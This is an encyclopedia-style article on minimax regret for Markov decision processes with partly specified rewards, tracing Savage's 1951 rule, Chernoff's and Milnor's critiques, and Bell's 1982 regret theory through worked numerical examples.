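# Minimax regret for Markov decision processes with unknown rewards, and its relation to Bell's regret theory

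## Choosing a policy when the reward function is unknown

Minimax regret is a rule for making a decision when nobody knows how probable the various possibilities are. The decision maker works out the most that each option could fall short of the best option available, then picks the option for which this maximum shortfall is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the rule in 1951. From the 2000s onwards, computer scientists applied it to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice, for cases in which the user knows only part of the reward function that defines the goal. The decision analyst David Bell's regret theory of 1982 is a separate account of how people choose, although some writers credit Bell with Savage's rule. The two share only the comparison between the chosen option and the one forgone.

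### Markov decision processes and visitation frequencies

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment that responds partly by chance. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a numerical reward r(s, a) and moves to state t with probability P(t | s, a). A reward received k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count less. A distribution α gives the probability of starting in each state.

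A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, to take in each state. Its value is the expected total of discounted rewards under that rule, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. The textbook way to compute value works from state to state. For a policy π that always takes the same action in the same state, the value of being in s is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

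V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σₜ P(t | s, π(s)) V(t)

When the rewards are uncertain, another way of writing value is more useful, because it separates what a policy does from what it earns. The visitation frequency of a state-action pair is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, use the name "occupancy frequency" and define it as a sum over all steps from 0 onwards:

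f(s, a) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step k)

The probability on the right depends on the starting distribution, the transitions and the policy, but not on the reward. The policy's value is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's frequency times its reward, which is r·f in vector notation.

A policy's frequencies determine the policy in every state it reaches, because dividing f(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s. A list of non-negative numbers is a possible f if and only if the total frequency of each state t equals the probability of starting in t plus γ times the flow into t from all state-action pairs. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing an f from the set F of all frequencies that meet this condition.

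With f fixed, a policy's value r·f is linear in r. Doubling every reward doubles the value, and the value under the average of two reward functions is the average of the values under each. The frequencies of any policy sum to 1/(1 − γ), because step k contributes γᵏ in total whatever the agent does. So adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy.

### Why rewards are hard to state

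All of this assumes that the rewards r(s, a) are known. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why users struggle to specify them. First, people find it very hard to quantify how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, even when they know which they prefer. Second, there are many rewards to specify. A small problem in the paper, sharing three units of computing resource between two servers, has 90 states and 10 actions, and so 900 state-action pairs. Third, people confuse immediate reward with long-term value. For example, a corridor may be valuable because it leads to the goal. A user who also gives the corridor a high reward of its own counts the goal twice, and the agent may linger there.

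Some direct evidence supports the last of these. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants had to set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases the reward function failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of food and water, the policy it made optimal performed differently from the intended one. As they worked, about 83% of participants described ranking how good it was to be in each of the four conditions, and only 30% remarked on how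 rewards accumulate over time.

One participant assigned rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 a step, because walking to the food risks thirst and its penalties. This happens even though each number seems reasonable by itself. The study covered a single toy problem, so its percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

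Reward functions remain hard to specify even when a language model writes them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward function as program code, trains an agent on it, and revises the code based on the results. Such rewards typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmarks. But on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reward that ships with the benchmark, and both human raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. Two raters are very few, but stronger evidence comes from two policies that the researchers scripted by hand. One hops along facing backwards and the other rocks in place, yet they earned a comparable reward for walking and crawling, so the fault in this case lay in the benchmark's own reward function.

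### The feasible reward set and the definition of minimax regret

A user who cannot specify the exact reward function can usually rule some out. The feasible reward set, written 𝓡, contains all the reward functions consistent with what the user has established so far. Regan and Boutilier list three sources for it: bounds that a user or expert states in advance, answers to questions, and constraints that follow from watching someone act. In the simplest case, the user gives a lower and an upper limit on the reward for each state-action pair. More generally, 𝓡 is a polytope, the set of reward functions that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. 𝓡 has to be bounded, because if some reward could be arbitrarily large, the loss from a poor policy could be too.

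Under different members of 𝓡 different policies may be optimal, so the user needs some way of ranking policies across the whole set. Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three steps. The first takes a policy f and a single reward function r, and measures how much value the policy loses against the best policy g for that reward function:

R(f, r) = max over g in F of (r·g − r·f)

This is the regret of f under r. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when f is optimal for r. The second step takes the worst case over the feasible reward set, which gives the maximum regret of the policy:

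MR(f, 𝓡) = max over r in 𝓡 of R(f, r)

The third step chooses the policy:

MMR(𝓡) = min over f in F of MR(f, 𝓡)

The number MMR(𝓡) is the minimax regret, and any f that attains it is a minimax regret policy. The definition can be read as a game. The user commits to a policy, and an opponent who sees it picks a feasible reward function and a rival policy so that the user's policy falls as far short of the rival as possible. That reward function is the adversarial reward for the user's policy. Computing the minimax regret is complicated because the opponent's choices of reward function and rival policy interact.

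*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) extends this definition to an uncertain MDP, which is a finite set of candidate MDPs that share states and actions but may differ in transitions, rewards or both. A policy's regret in one candidate is still the optimal value there minus the policy's own value, and the minimax regret policy minimizes the largest regret across the candidates.

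Let f be a minimax regret policy and δ the minimax regret. Then no policy beats f by more than δ under any feasible reward function, and no other policy guarantees a smaller bound. The bound follows from the two maximizations. For any feasible reward function r and any rival policy g, the difference r·g − r·f is at most R(f, r), since the first step took the maximum over all rivals. R(f, r) is at most MR(f, 𝓡), since the second step took the maximum over all rewards, and MR(f, 𝓡) equals δ. If δ is 0, f is optimal for every reward function still in the set, and the user doesn't need to specify the rewards any further.

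The guarantee concerns expected value, so a single unlucky run can still turn out much worse than δ implies. It also holds only if the true reward function is in the set. The participant who rewarded the agent for standing at the water might have put narrow intervals around those four numbers, and the guarantee would then have covered a range of reward functions that quite possibly all misrepresented the task.

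### An example, and two rival rules

In a simple example MDP, the agent's only real decision is whether to take a long or a short route from the start state. Both routes lead to an end state where it stays forever with reward 0. The policy Careful takes the long route and Short takes the short one. The long route earns 2 under both reward functions, r1 and r2, while the short route earns 10 under r1 and 1 under r2. Each policy has a visitation frequency of 1 on its own route and 0 on the other, so its value is the reward for its route.

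| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Worst value | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Short | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Minimax regret selects Short, with δ = 1. Following Short loses at most 1 compared with the best policy for the true reward function, while following Careful can lose 8. The answer would be the same if the reward for the short route could lie anywhere between 1 and 10, because Careful's regret is largest when that reward is 10 and Short's is largest when it is 1. In general, when the feasible reward set is a polytope, the regret of a fixed policy reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, because that regret is a maximum of linear functions of r.

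The table compares only unmixed policies, which take one fixed action in each state. A policy that chose between the two routes at random, with suitable probabilities, would have a lower maximum regret than either. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that hedging against several possibilities generally requires randomising. Lutz and colleagues still consider only unmixed policies, mainly because there are finitely many to search, but acknowledge that randomised ones may do better on some problems.

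Most research on planning with an uncertain MDP has used a different rule, maximin, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case value (max over f of min over r of r·f). In the example the worst values are 2 and 1, so maximin selects Careful, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Regan and Boutilier object that maximin leads to conservative policies, and Rigter and colleagues describe policies that perform poorly in most possible scenarios because the planner prepared for the worst one. Minimax regret penalizes a policy under r only if some other policy would have done better under that same r, so a reward function under which every policy does badly has no special weight. Unlike minimax regret, however, maximin provides a floor on the value itself. Careful is certain to be worth at least 2 and Short is not, so a user who has to meet a fixed target of 2 has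 good reason to prefer Careful.

The two rules also respond differently to how the user happens to write down the rewards. Suppose the user adds 5 to the value of both policies under r2 and leaves r1 alone. Careful is now worth 2 under r1 and 7 under r2, and Short is worth 10 and 6. The regrets are unchanged, because the 5 is added to both the best policy's value and the value of the policy compared with it, and cancels. But the worst values are now 2 for Careful and 6 for Short, so maximin switches to Short. Any constant above 1 would have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, adding just 0.25 to every reward in r2, including the end state's, adds 5 to every policy's value. Such a constant doesn't change which policy is best under r2, and users who describe their preferences have no obvious reason to pick one constant over another, so it seems odd for the choice of policy to depend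 on it.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, discuss a version of this problem in general decision theory, where possible states of the world correspond to feasible reward functions. If every profit a firm could make in a recession is lower than every profit it could make in a boom, maximin ranks the firm's options by their recession profits alone. In one of their examples, the first option yields 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, and the second yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option, and would still do so if the 10 were 19.5. Minimax regret selects the first, because its largest shortfall is 1 and the second's is 10. If the 10 becomes 19.5, the second option's largest shortfall falls to 0.5, and minimax regret selects it instead. The two rules agree whenever the best attainable value is the same under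 every possibility, because each policy's largest regret is then that value minus the policy's worst-case value. They disagree in the Careful and Short example because the best values there differ, at 10 and 2.

Minimax regret is still sensitive to scale. Dividing all the values under r1 by 10 makes Careful worth 0.2 and Short worth 1 under that reward function. Careful's maximum regret falls to 0.8 while Short's stays at 1, so the rule now selects Careful, even though the best policy under each reward function has not changed. The rule therefore requires a common unit in which a loss of 1 under r1 matters as much as a loss of 1 under r2, as does any rule that trades off losses under one reward function against losses under another. This requirement is hard to meet when the reward functions represent different guesses about what someone wants.

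The third option is to put probabilities on the reward functions and maximise expected value. If r1 has probability p, Short has an expected value of 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, which exceeds Careful's 2 when p is above 1/9. Because value is linear in the reward, a policy's expected value is its value under the average reward function, so the user can solve one ordinary MDP with that average. Regan and Boutilier say that minimax decisions are often easier to compute than decisions that maximise expected value. This is hard to accept for a single choice of policy with only the rewards uncertain, because the averaging shortcut applies and finding a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, as Oh and Kim point out. No known method for an NP-hard problem is fast on every instance.

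The better argument for minimax regret is that it needs no probabilities and gives a bound that holds whatever they are. Ignoring probabilities is a disadvantage when trustworthy ones exist. If r1 has only a one per cent chance of being right, Short has an expected value of 1.09 and Careful still has 2, yet minimax regret selects Short as before. The expected loss of 0.91 is within the bound, because an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them, but someone who believed the one per cent would be better off with Careful.

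### Regret of a policy and regret while learning

In reinforcement learning, "regret" usually means the gap between the optimal value and the value of the agent's current policy, summed over the many episodes in which the agent learns about an initially unknown environment. Rigter and colleagues contrast this total with the regret in their own work, which is measured for one fixed policy over a single episode, with an adversary setting the unknown parameters. In the theory of online learning, "minimax regret" accordingly means the smallest worst-case total that any learning algorithm can guarantee over a class of problems. Researchers usually report it as a rate of growth, such as proportional to the square root of the number of steps.

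Suppose the agent chooses between the two routes 100 times and knows that only r1 and r2 are possible, and that r2 is the true reward function. A planner who has committed to Short has a regret of 1 under the three-step definition, and a cumulative regret of 100 over all the choices. A learner that tries the short route once, sees a reward of 1 and then switches to the long route for good has a cumulative regret of 1. If r1 were true, the same learner would see a reward of 10, stay with the short route and have no regret.

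The learner's advantage comes from observing the reward. When the reward function represents what a particular user wants, the agent usually can't observe it, and Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction often assumed in the RL literature". In their setting, the agent gets information by asking the user, who can answer about any state and action whether or not the agent has been there, so exploring doesn't conflict with collecting reward. Learning by trial may also be unacceptable in uses such as medical decision making, which Rigter and colleagues have in mind, because regulators must examine a policy before anyone follows it. The policy must then be fixed in advance, and the relevant loss is the one that this fixed policy would incur.

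## Savage's minimax regret rule and its critics, from 1951

### From Wald's rule to Savage's

Minimax regret began as an amendment to a rule in statistics. During the 1940s Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a theory in which the statistician's job is to choose actions rather than to state conclusions. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods. The better decision depends on the proportion of defective units, which the inspector doesn't know, and testing the whole lot would cost too much, so the inspector tests a sample. For any given proportion of defectives, each procedure for deciding from a sample has a risk, which is its expected loss. An inspector who had probabilities for the different proportions could pick the procedure with the lowest average risk. An inspector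 without them can use the minimax solution, which is the procedure whose highest risk over all the possible proportions is as low as possible.

Wald counted a loss as a negative income, so an act that earns 2 has a loss of −2. Minimizing the greatest loss is therefore the same as maximizing the lowest income, which makes Wald's rule maximin. In a 1951 article on the theory, Leonard Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it could lead people to disregard any amount of relevant evidence. The econometrician Manski quotes the passage in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

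Savage instead measured the loss of an act relative to the best act available in the same state of the world. If policies replace acts and reward functions replace states of the world, this loss is the regret of a policy, although Savage preferred the word "loss".

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, explains the change with the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs him 1 whether or not it was sound. Using it gains him 1 if it is sound and costs him 10 if it is defective. Under Wald's rule he throws it away, because that limits the worst outcome to −1. This may be sensible, but now suppose he can test the ladder for free, and the test is right 95% of the time for both kinds of ladder. If he uses the ladder only when it passes, his expected income is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45 with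 a defective ladder and 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 with a sound one. Since −1.45 is worse than −1, he still throws the ladder away under Wald's rule, and he would do the same with any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder.

Savage's rule does use the test. The man's best result is −1 if the ladder is defective and 1 if it is sound. Throwing the ladder away whatever the test shows can therefore leave him 2 short of his best result, while acting on the test can leave him at most 0.45 short.

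Savage claimed little credit for the amendment. Wald had treated as typical those problems in which the best attainable income is zero in every state, and in such problems the two rules coincide. Savage thought the version with losses was Wald's own idea until Wald denied it in conversation. The Swiss economist Jürg Niehans had independently proposed the rule in 1948, in a German-language article on how prices form under uncertainty.

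### How far Savage endorsed the rule

Regan and Boutilier write that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. Savage's 1954 book largely supports them. By then he believed that a rational person has a personal probability for every event, which leaves no fundamental role for a rule that doesn't use probabilities. He wrote that a categorical defence of the rule "seems definitely out of the question", and gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Taking the bet loses 1 unit if the engines survive, and declining it forgoes a gain of 1 unit if they don't. Because these losses are equal, the minimax choice is to decide by tossing a fair coin. Savage expected his readers would much rather bet against obsolescence.

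Savage did offer a limited defence of the rule. Suppose the minimax act can lose at most a small amount, and an adviser with a tip from a broker urges another act that could lose many times as much. The decision maker can answer that the small bound holds whatever the adviser knows. Even a believer in personal probability might give this answer, because people's probabilities are often too vague to act on with confidence. The argument depends on the minimax loss being small, which Savage thought happened often in statistics because observations are cheap compared with what is at stake. If the minimax loss is large, this reply is much weaker.

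Another example in the book, which Savage attributes to Herman Rubin, shows how much accuracy a person who follows the rule can give up for a tiny gain. Someone sees n tosses of a biased coin and must estimate the probability p of heads, with a loss equal to the squared error. The usual estimate is the fraction of heads, and its expected loss is p(1 − p)/n. The minimax estimate moves that fraction slightly towards 1/2, and its expected loss is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate is better by about 0.6% when p is exactly 1/2. Once p is more than 0.04 away from 1/2, the usual estimate is better, by 3.5% at p = 0.6 and by much more as p nears 0 or 1. To prefer the minimax estimate, a person would have to be at least 84% sure that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Savage concluded that the rule is "at best a rule of thumb".

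In the preface to the second edition, dated 1971, Savage withdrew even that limited support and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" statistical devices of his day.

### Randomising and the least favourable prior

Both Wald and Savage assumed that a decision maker can choose at random. The comparison between Careful, worth 2 under both reward functions, and Short, worth 10 under r1 and 1 under r2, did not include this possibility. Suppose the agent chooses Short with probability q and Careful otherwise. Its expected regret is 8(1 − q) under r1, where Careful is worth 8 less than Short, and q under r2, where Short is worth 1 less than Careful. Raising q reduces the regret under r1 and increases it under r2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 8/9. Randomising therefore reduces the maximum regret from 1, the result of always choosing Short, to 8/9.

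The number 8/9 also appears in a calculation with probabilities. If r1 has probability p, the expected regret of Careful is 8p and that of Short is 1 − p. A user who trusts p chooses the policy with the smaller expected regret. This smaller regret is largest when p = 1/9, where both policies have an expected regret of 8/9. Statisticians call these probabilities the least favourable prior, because they leave a user who knows them with more expected regret than any other prior would.

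The two numbers match because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The easy half of the theorem follows because a policy's expected regret under any prior is an average of its regrets, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The user can therefore keep expected regret at or below the minimax regret under any prior. The harder half is that under some prior, the lowest expected regret the user can achieve equals the minimax regret.

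A picture makes the harder half plausible. Plot each policy as a point, with its regret under r1 on the horizontal axis and its regret under r2 on the vertical axis. Careful is at (8, 0), Short is at (0, 1), and the mixtures of the two fill the straight line between them. Now imagine a square with one corner at the origin that grows until it touches this line. A policy lies in the square of side c if and only if its maximum regret is at most c, so the first point that the square touches is the minimax regret policy. The square touches the line at (8/9, 8/9). With R₁ and R₂ for the regrets under r1 and r2, every point on the line satisfies

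(1/9)R₁ + (8/9)R₂ = 8/9

The left side is the expected regret when r1 has probability 1/9, so every policy on the line has an expected regret of 8/9 under that prior, which is the least favourable one. With more policies, the mixtures fill a convex region instead of a line. A convex region has no dents, so a straight line always fits between it and the square when they first touch, and the slope of that line gives the prior. Without randomising, the two policies give only two separate points, and the square can grow between them to side 1 before it touches either.

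The theorem also gives a way to check a proposed answer. Any policy's maximum regret is an upper limit on the minimax regret, and for any prior, the lowest achievable average regret is a lower limit. If the two are equal, the policy achieves the minimax regret. Savage uses this check in a puzzle about three coins, which are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. The player must say whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, loses 8 for a wrong answer, and may first pay 1 to inspect a coin. Guessing by the toss of a fair coin, without an inspection, limits the expected loss to 4. Always inspecting the first coin raises the limit to 5, because that coin could be the odd one. But a player who inspects a coin at random and guesses that the odd one is of the other kind is wrong one time in three, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or 3⅔. To confirm that nothing does better, Savage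 gives equal probability to the six possible arrangements. The average loss is then 4 without inspecting, 5 for inspecting and ignoring the result, 6⅓ for guessing the same kind as the inspected coin, and 3⅔ for guessing the other kind.

The regret of 8/9 is an expected value, calculated before the draw. With probability 1/9 the draw selects Careful, the long route, and the agent's regret can then be as high as 8. A user who believed that r1 had probability 1/9 would gain nothing from randomising, since Careful, Short and every mixture of them have the same expected regret under that belief. Savage could find no convincing way to interpret such a prior as anyone's opinion and treated it as a mathematical device. He also rejected the idea, which he had heard from others, that a minimax rule assumes nature to be hostile.

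### Chernoff's objection

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff published the objection that Manski lists first among the arguments against minimax regret. Suppose a third route opens in the example, and a policy called Detour takes it. Detour is worth −1 under r1 and 12 under r2. The values of Careful and Short do not change, but the best attainable value under r2 rises from 2 to 12, so their regrets under r2 each rise by 10.

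| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Short | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Detour | −1 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Among unmixed policies, the rule selected Short before Detour was added and now selects Careful. Adding Detour reverses the ranking of the other two policies even though the rule doesn't select Detour, an effect called menu dependence. Savage compares it to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken.

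The answer in this example looks less strange if the user can randomise. Choosing Short and Detour with probability 1/2 each gives a regret of 5.5 under both reward functions. No mixture does better, because when r1 and r2 are equally likely, Short and Detour each have an expected regret of 5.5 and Careful has 9. Before Detour was added, the user chose Short with probability 8/9 and Careful with probability 1/9. Now the user never chooses Careful and chooses Detour half the time, so the choice has at least moved towards the option that was added.

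But randomising doesn't remove the problem in general. Take three policies with values of 10, 8 and 4 under r1, and 5, 8 and 10 under r2. Their maximum regrets are 5, 2 and 6, so the rule selects the policy worth 8 under both. No mixture improves on it, because with r1 and r2 equally likely its expected regret is 2, against 2.5 and 3 for the others. Now add a policy worth 15 under r1 and −10 under r2. The best value under r1 rises to 15, and the maximum regrets of the original three become 5, 7 and 11. The rule now selects the policy worth 10 under r1 and 5 under r2. Again no mixture does better, because with a probability of 0.7 on r1 that policy has an expected regret of 5 and all the others have more. The new policy changes the choice even though the rule gives it no probability. Savage, who allowed randomising throughout, described this phenomenon and showed that it occurs over whole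 ranges of values.

Savage conceded the objection but denied that it was fatal. He agreed that it would be absurd to claim that minimax regret picks out the best act, but he knew of nobody who claimed this. He also noted that any method that avoids menu dependence must rank all acts in a single fixed order. The sure-thing principle says that someone who would prefer one act to another whether or not an event occurs should also prefer it without knowing whether the event occurs. If the fixed order satisfies this principle too, the person is in effect already using probabilities. Maximin ranks acts in a fixed order but violates the principle, and Savage thought that this made its ranking absurd as an expression of preference.

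### The axioms of Milnor, and of Puppe, Schlag and Stoye

The mathematician John Milnor made this kind of trade-off precise in 1954. He wrote a decision problem as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state, and asked which conditions, or axioms, various rules satisfy. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz had derived his own rule from axioms before Milnor's paper appeared, and had credited the axioms to a discussion paper by Chernoff.

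Some of Milnor's axioms are uncontroversial for all the rules he compared. The ranking should be complete and consistent, the labels of the rows and columns shouldn't matter, an option with a higher value in every column should rank higher, and the ranking should survive when the values change gradually to a limit. The rules differ over four others:

- Row adjunction: adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones. Other writers call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
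- Column linearity: adding the same number to every value in one column doesn't change the ranking.
- Column duplication: listing the same state twice doesn't change the ranking.
- Convexity: if two options tie, choosing between them by the toss of a coin is at least as good as either.

No rule can satisfy the whole list, so each of the well-known ones gives something up.

| Rule | How it ranks options | What it gives up | An example |
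|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | By average value, with all states equally likely | Column duplication | Listing r2 nine times moves the choice from Short to Careful |
| Maximin | By worst value | Column linearity | Adding 5 to both values under r2 moves the choice from Careful to Short |
| Hurwicz | By a weighted average of best and worst value | Column linearity and convexity | Values of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) tie, but a coin toss between them ranks lower |
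| Minimax regret | By largest shortfall from the best option in each state | Row adjunction | Adding Detour moves the choice from Short to Careful |

Column linearity and column duplication both seem hard to give up when a reward function is only partly specified, because the constant in a reward function is usually arbitrary, and so is the number of slightly different candidates a user writes down. Minimax regret satisfies both axioms but violates row adjunction.

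The derivation of minimax regret from the axioms also relies mainly on column linearity. In the original example, adding 8 to every value under r2 makes the best value 10 under both reward functions, and by column linearity the ranking can't change. Minimax regret and maximin give the same ranking when the best values are equal, so the rest of the proof can reuse the argument for maximin.

Puppe and Schlag (2009) found little intuitive appeal in column linearity and followed Chernoff in using a different axiom. Their independence axiom requires the ranking of the options to stay the same when there is a fixed probability that the decision maker's choice will make no difference and an outcome that depends only on the state will occur instead. They also state a weaker form of menu independence that minimax regret does satisfy. Under this form, a new option does not change the ranking of the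 existing options if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Detour fails this condition because it is worth 12 under r2, where the best existing policy is worth 2. If Detour were worth only 2 under r2, the best values would still be 10 and 2, so the regrets of Careful and Short would not change.

These axioms single out minimax regret only if the ranges of possible values in the different states overlap. Puppe and Schlag show that otherwise a rule could ignore a whole group of states and still satisfy every axiom. The Careful and Short example narrowly fails this requirement. If the only possible values are 2 and 10 under r1, and 1 and 2 under r2, the ranges meet only at 2, but the proof requires them to share an interval. This limits what the axioms can establish for reward functions, because the axioms don't supply the common unit that minimax regret requires.

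*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brought several of these systems into one framework and extended one of them to menus that include every randomised mixture of the options. It also equated the ambiguity that a person perceives, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities, with menu dependence in that person's choices, that is, with failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives. A companion paper, *Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (Stoye, 2011), gave axioms for minimax regret and for its main rivals in statistics. The axioms show what someone who adopts the rule is committed to, but they can't show whether giving up row adjunction is reasonable.

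### When the menu should matter

The usual defence of menu dependence is that a menu carries information about what was achievable. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes an action's maximum regret as its greatest distance from optimality across all states. If someone wants to stay close to the best attainable result, it seems right that their choice should depend on what is attainable. Before Detour was added, Short was never more than 1 below the best policy. With Detour on the menu, Short can be 11 below, and the user may reasonably treat that as new information about Short.

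Whether this is convincing depends on the kind of information involved. A menu can be evidence about the rewards. If somebody built the third route because they expected it to yield a high reward, its existence is a reason to take r2 more seriously, and a user who learns this should revise the probabilities of the reward functions or drop some of them from the feasible reward set. Minimax regret does neither, and it responds to Detour in the same way even if the route opened by accident. In the example, nothing has made r2 more likely, and the values of Careful and Short are unchanged. A user who cares only about the value of the policy followed has therefore learned nothing relevant to the choice between those two. Anyone who controls which routes are open can also manipulate such a user, moving the choice from Short to Careful by opening a route the user will never take.

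Defenders of the rule might instead appeal to how people feel when they find out what they missed, but then it should matter whether they do find out. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, modifies the rule for people who see only the outcome of their own choice. On this account, a person feels regret only if they know that some other option would have been better. Someone who follows Careful and receives 2 can't tell r1 from r2, and no other policy is at least as good under both, so by this definition Careful has no regret. Short still has a regret of 1, because receiving 1 reveals that r2 is true. The modified rule therefore selects Careful with or without Detour, which reverses Savage's original answer. Anyone who defends the original answer must hold that a shortfall matters even if nobody notices it.

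The defence is strongest when there is someone to complain about the shortfall. Savage proposed a second reading of his rule, for a group whose members want the same things but disagree about the probabilities. Each member judges the loss from each act, and the group takes the act whose largest judged loss is smallest. If one member is certain of r1 and another is certain of r2, then without Detour the second member puts the loss from Short at only 1, which is easy to accept. With Detour available, the second member puts the loss from Short at 11, and the first member puts the loss from Detour at 11. The loss from Careful is 8 in one member's opinion and 10 in the other's, which makes it a plausible compromise even though neither would have picked it alone. Savage remarks that it would not be strange for a banquet committee to be about to agree on chicken, hear that goose was also available,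 and settle on duck.

Savage had reservations about the group version too. Members might lie about their probabilities to influence the result. He also called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because column duplication gives one member's opinion as much weight as an opinion that fifty members share.

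## Bell's regret theory of 1982

Under Savage's rule, a shortfall from the best option counts as regret whether or not anyone feels it. Bell, who worked at Harvard University, started from the feeling of regret. He wanted to know why people choose between monetary gambles as they do, and whether they are wrong to choose that way.

### Money as an incomplete description of an outcome

The standard theory of such choices is expected utility of final assets. A person assigns a number, the utility, to each total amount of money they could end up with. For each gamble, they multiply the utility of each amount by its probability and add up the results, then prefer the gamble with the larger sum. An outcome matters only for how much money it leaves the person with.

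People often choose in ways that expected utility theory doesn't allow. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) notes the usual explanation, that following the theory takes too much thought, but argues that mental shortcuts don't fully explain some of these choices. Suppose two people each end the day with $10,000, and one of them turned down a bet that morning that would have left them with $50,000. The theory gives both the same utility, but the one who turned down the bet may be much less happy. If people expect to feel such regret and will give up some money to avoid it, their choices will look inconsistent to anyone who records only the money.

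Bell's remedy was to keep averaging utilities but change how outcomes are described. Bell (1981) had already outlined the idea in a conference paper, *Explaining Utility Theory Paradoxes by Decision Regret*, which gave each outcome two attributes: how strongly the person prefers the final asset position, and how much regret or happiness they feel looking back on the decision. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately Peter Fishburn, published closely related theories in 1982.

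### The two-attribute utility function

Let x be the assets the person receives and y the assets they would have received from the other option. The utility function is

u(x, y) = v(x) + f(v(x) − v(y))

The function v measures how much the person values an amount of money when no risk or comparison is involved. It usually rises more slowly as the amount grows, because an extra $1,000 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. The function f adds the effect of the comparison. It is zero when both options would have paid the same, negative when the forgone option would have paid more (regret), and positive when it would have paid less (often called rejoicing).

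This form follows from three assumptions. First, the feeling depends only on the difference in value between the two results. Second, the two attributes contribute separately, so a person comparing gambles cares about the chances of being rich and of feeling regret, but not about whether the two occur together. Third, a person who never felt regret would simply maximise the average of v. This third assumption is strong because it leaves no room for a dislike of risk as such, so any caution has to come from the curvature of v or from regret.

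The policies Careful and Short can illustrate the formula if we treat them as bets that a person makes with their own money. Let v(x) = x, so that each unit of money is worth the same, and let f(z) = 1 − 0.8ᶻ. This f comes from a worked example by Loomes and Sugden, which *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes* (Laciana and Weber, 2008) discusses.

| Choice and case | Received | Forgone | Effect of comparison, f | Utility |
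|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, r1 | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 10.83 |
| Careful, r1 | 2 | 10 | −4.96 | −2.96 |
| Short, r2 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Careful, r2 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.20 |

With regret included, r1 counts for 10.83 + 2.96 = 13.79 in favour of Short, and r2 counts for 2.20 − 0.75 = 1.45 in favour of Careful. The person therefore prefers Short when the probability of r1 is above 1.45/15.24, or 9.5%, compared with 1/9, or 11.1%, without regret. The chance of missing out on 10 makes them a little more willing to take the bet. Unlike Savage's rule, the theory needs that probability to give an answer.

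The subtraction in this example works for any choice between two options whose results both become known. If one option beats the other by d in some case, that case counts in its favour by

h(d) = d + f(d) − f(−d)

The first term is the extra value, the second is the rejoicing of someone who chose the better option, and the third is the regret they avoided. With the f above, h(d) = d + 1.25ᵈ − 0.8ᵈ. The person multiplies h in each case by the probability of that case, adds the results, and chooses the option with the larger total.

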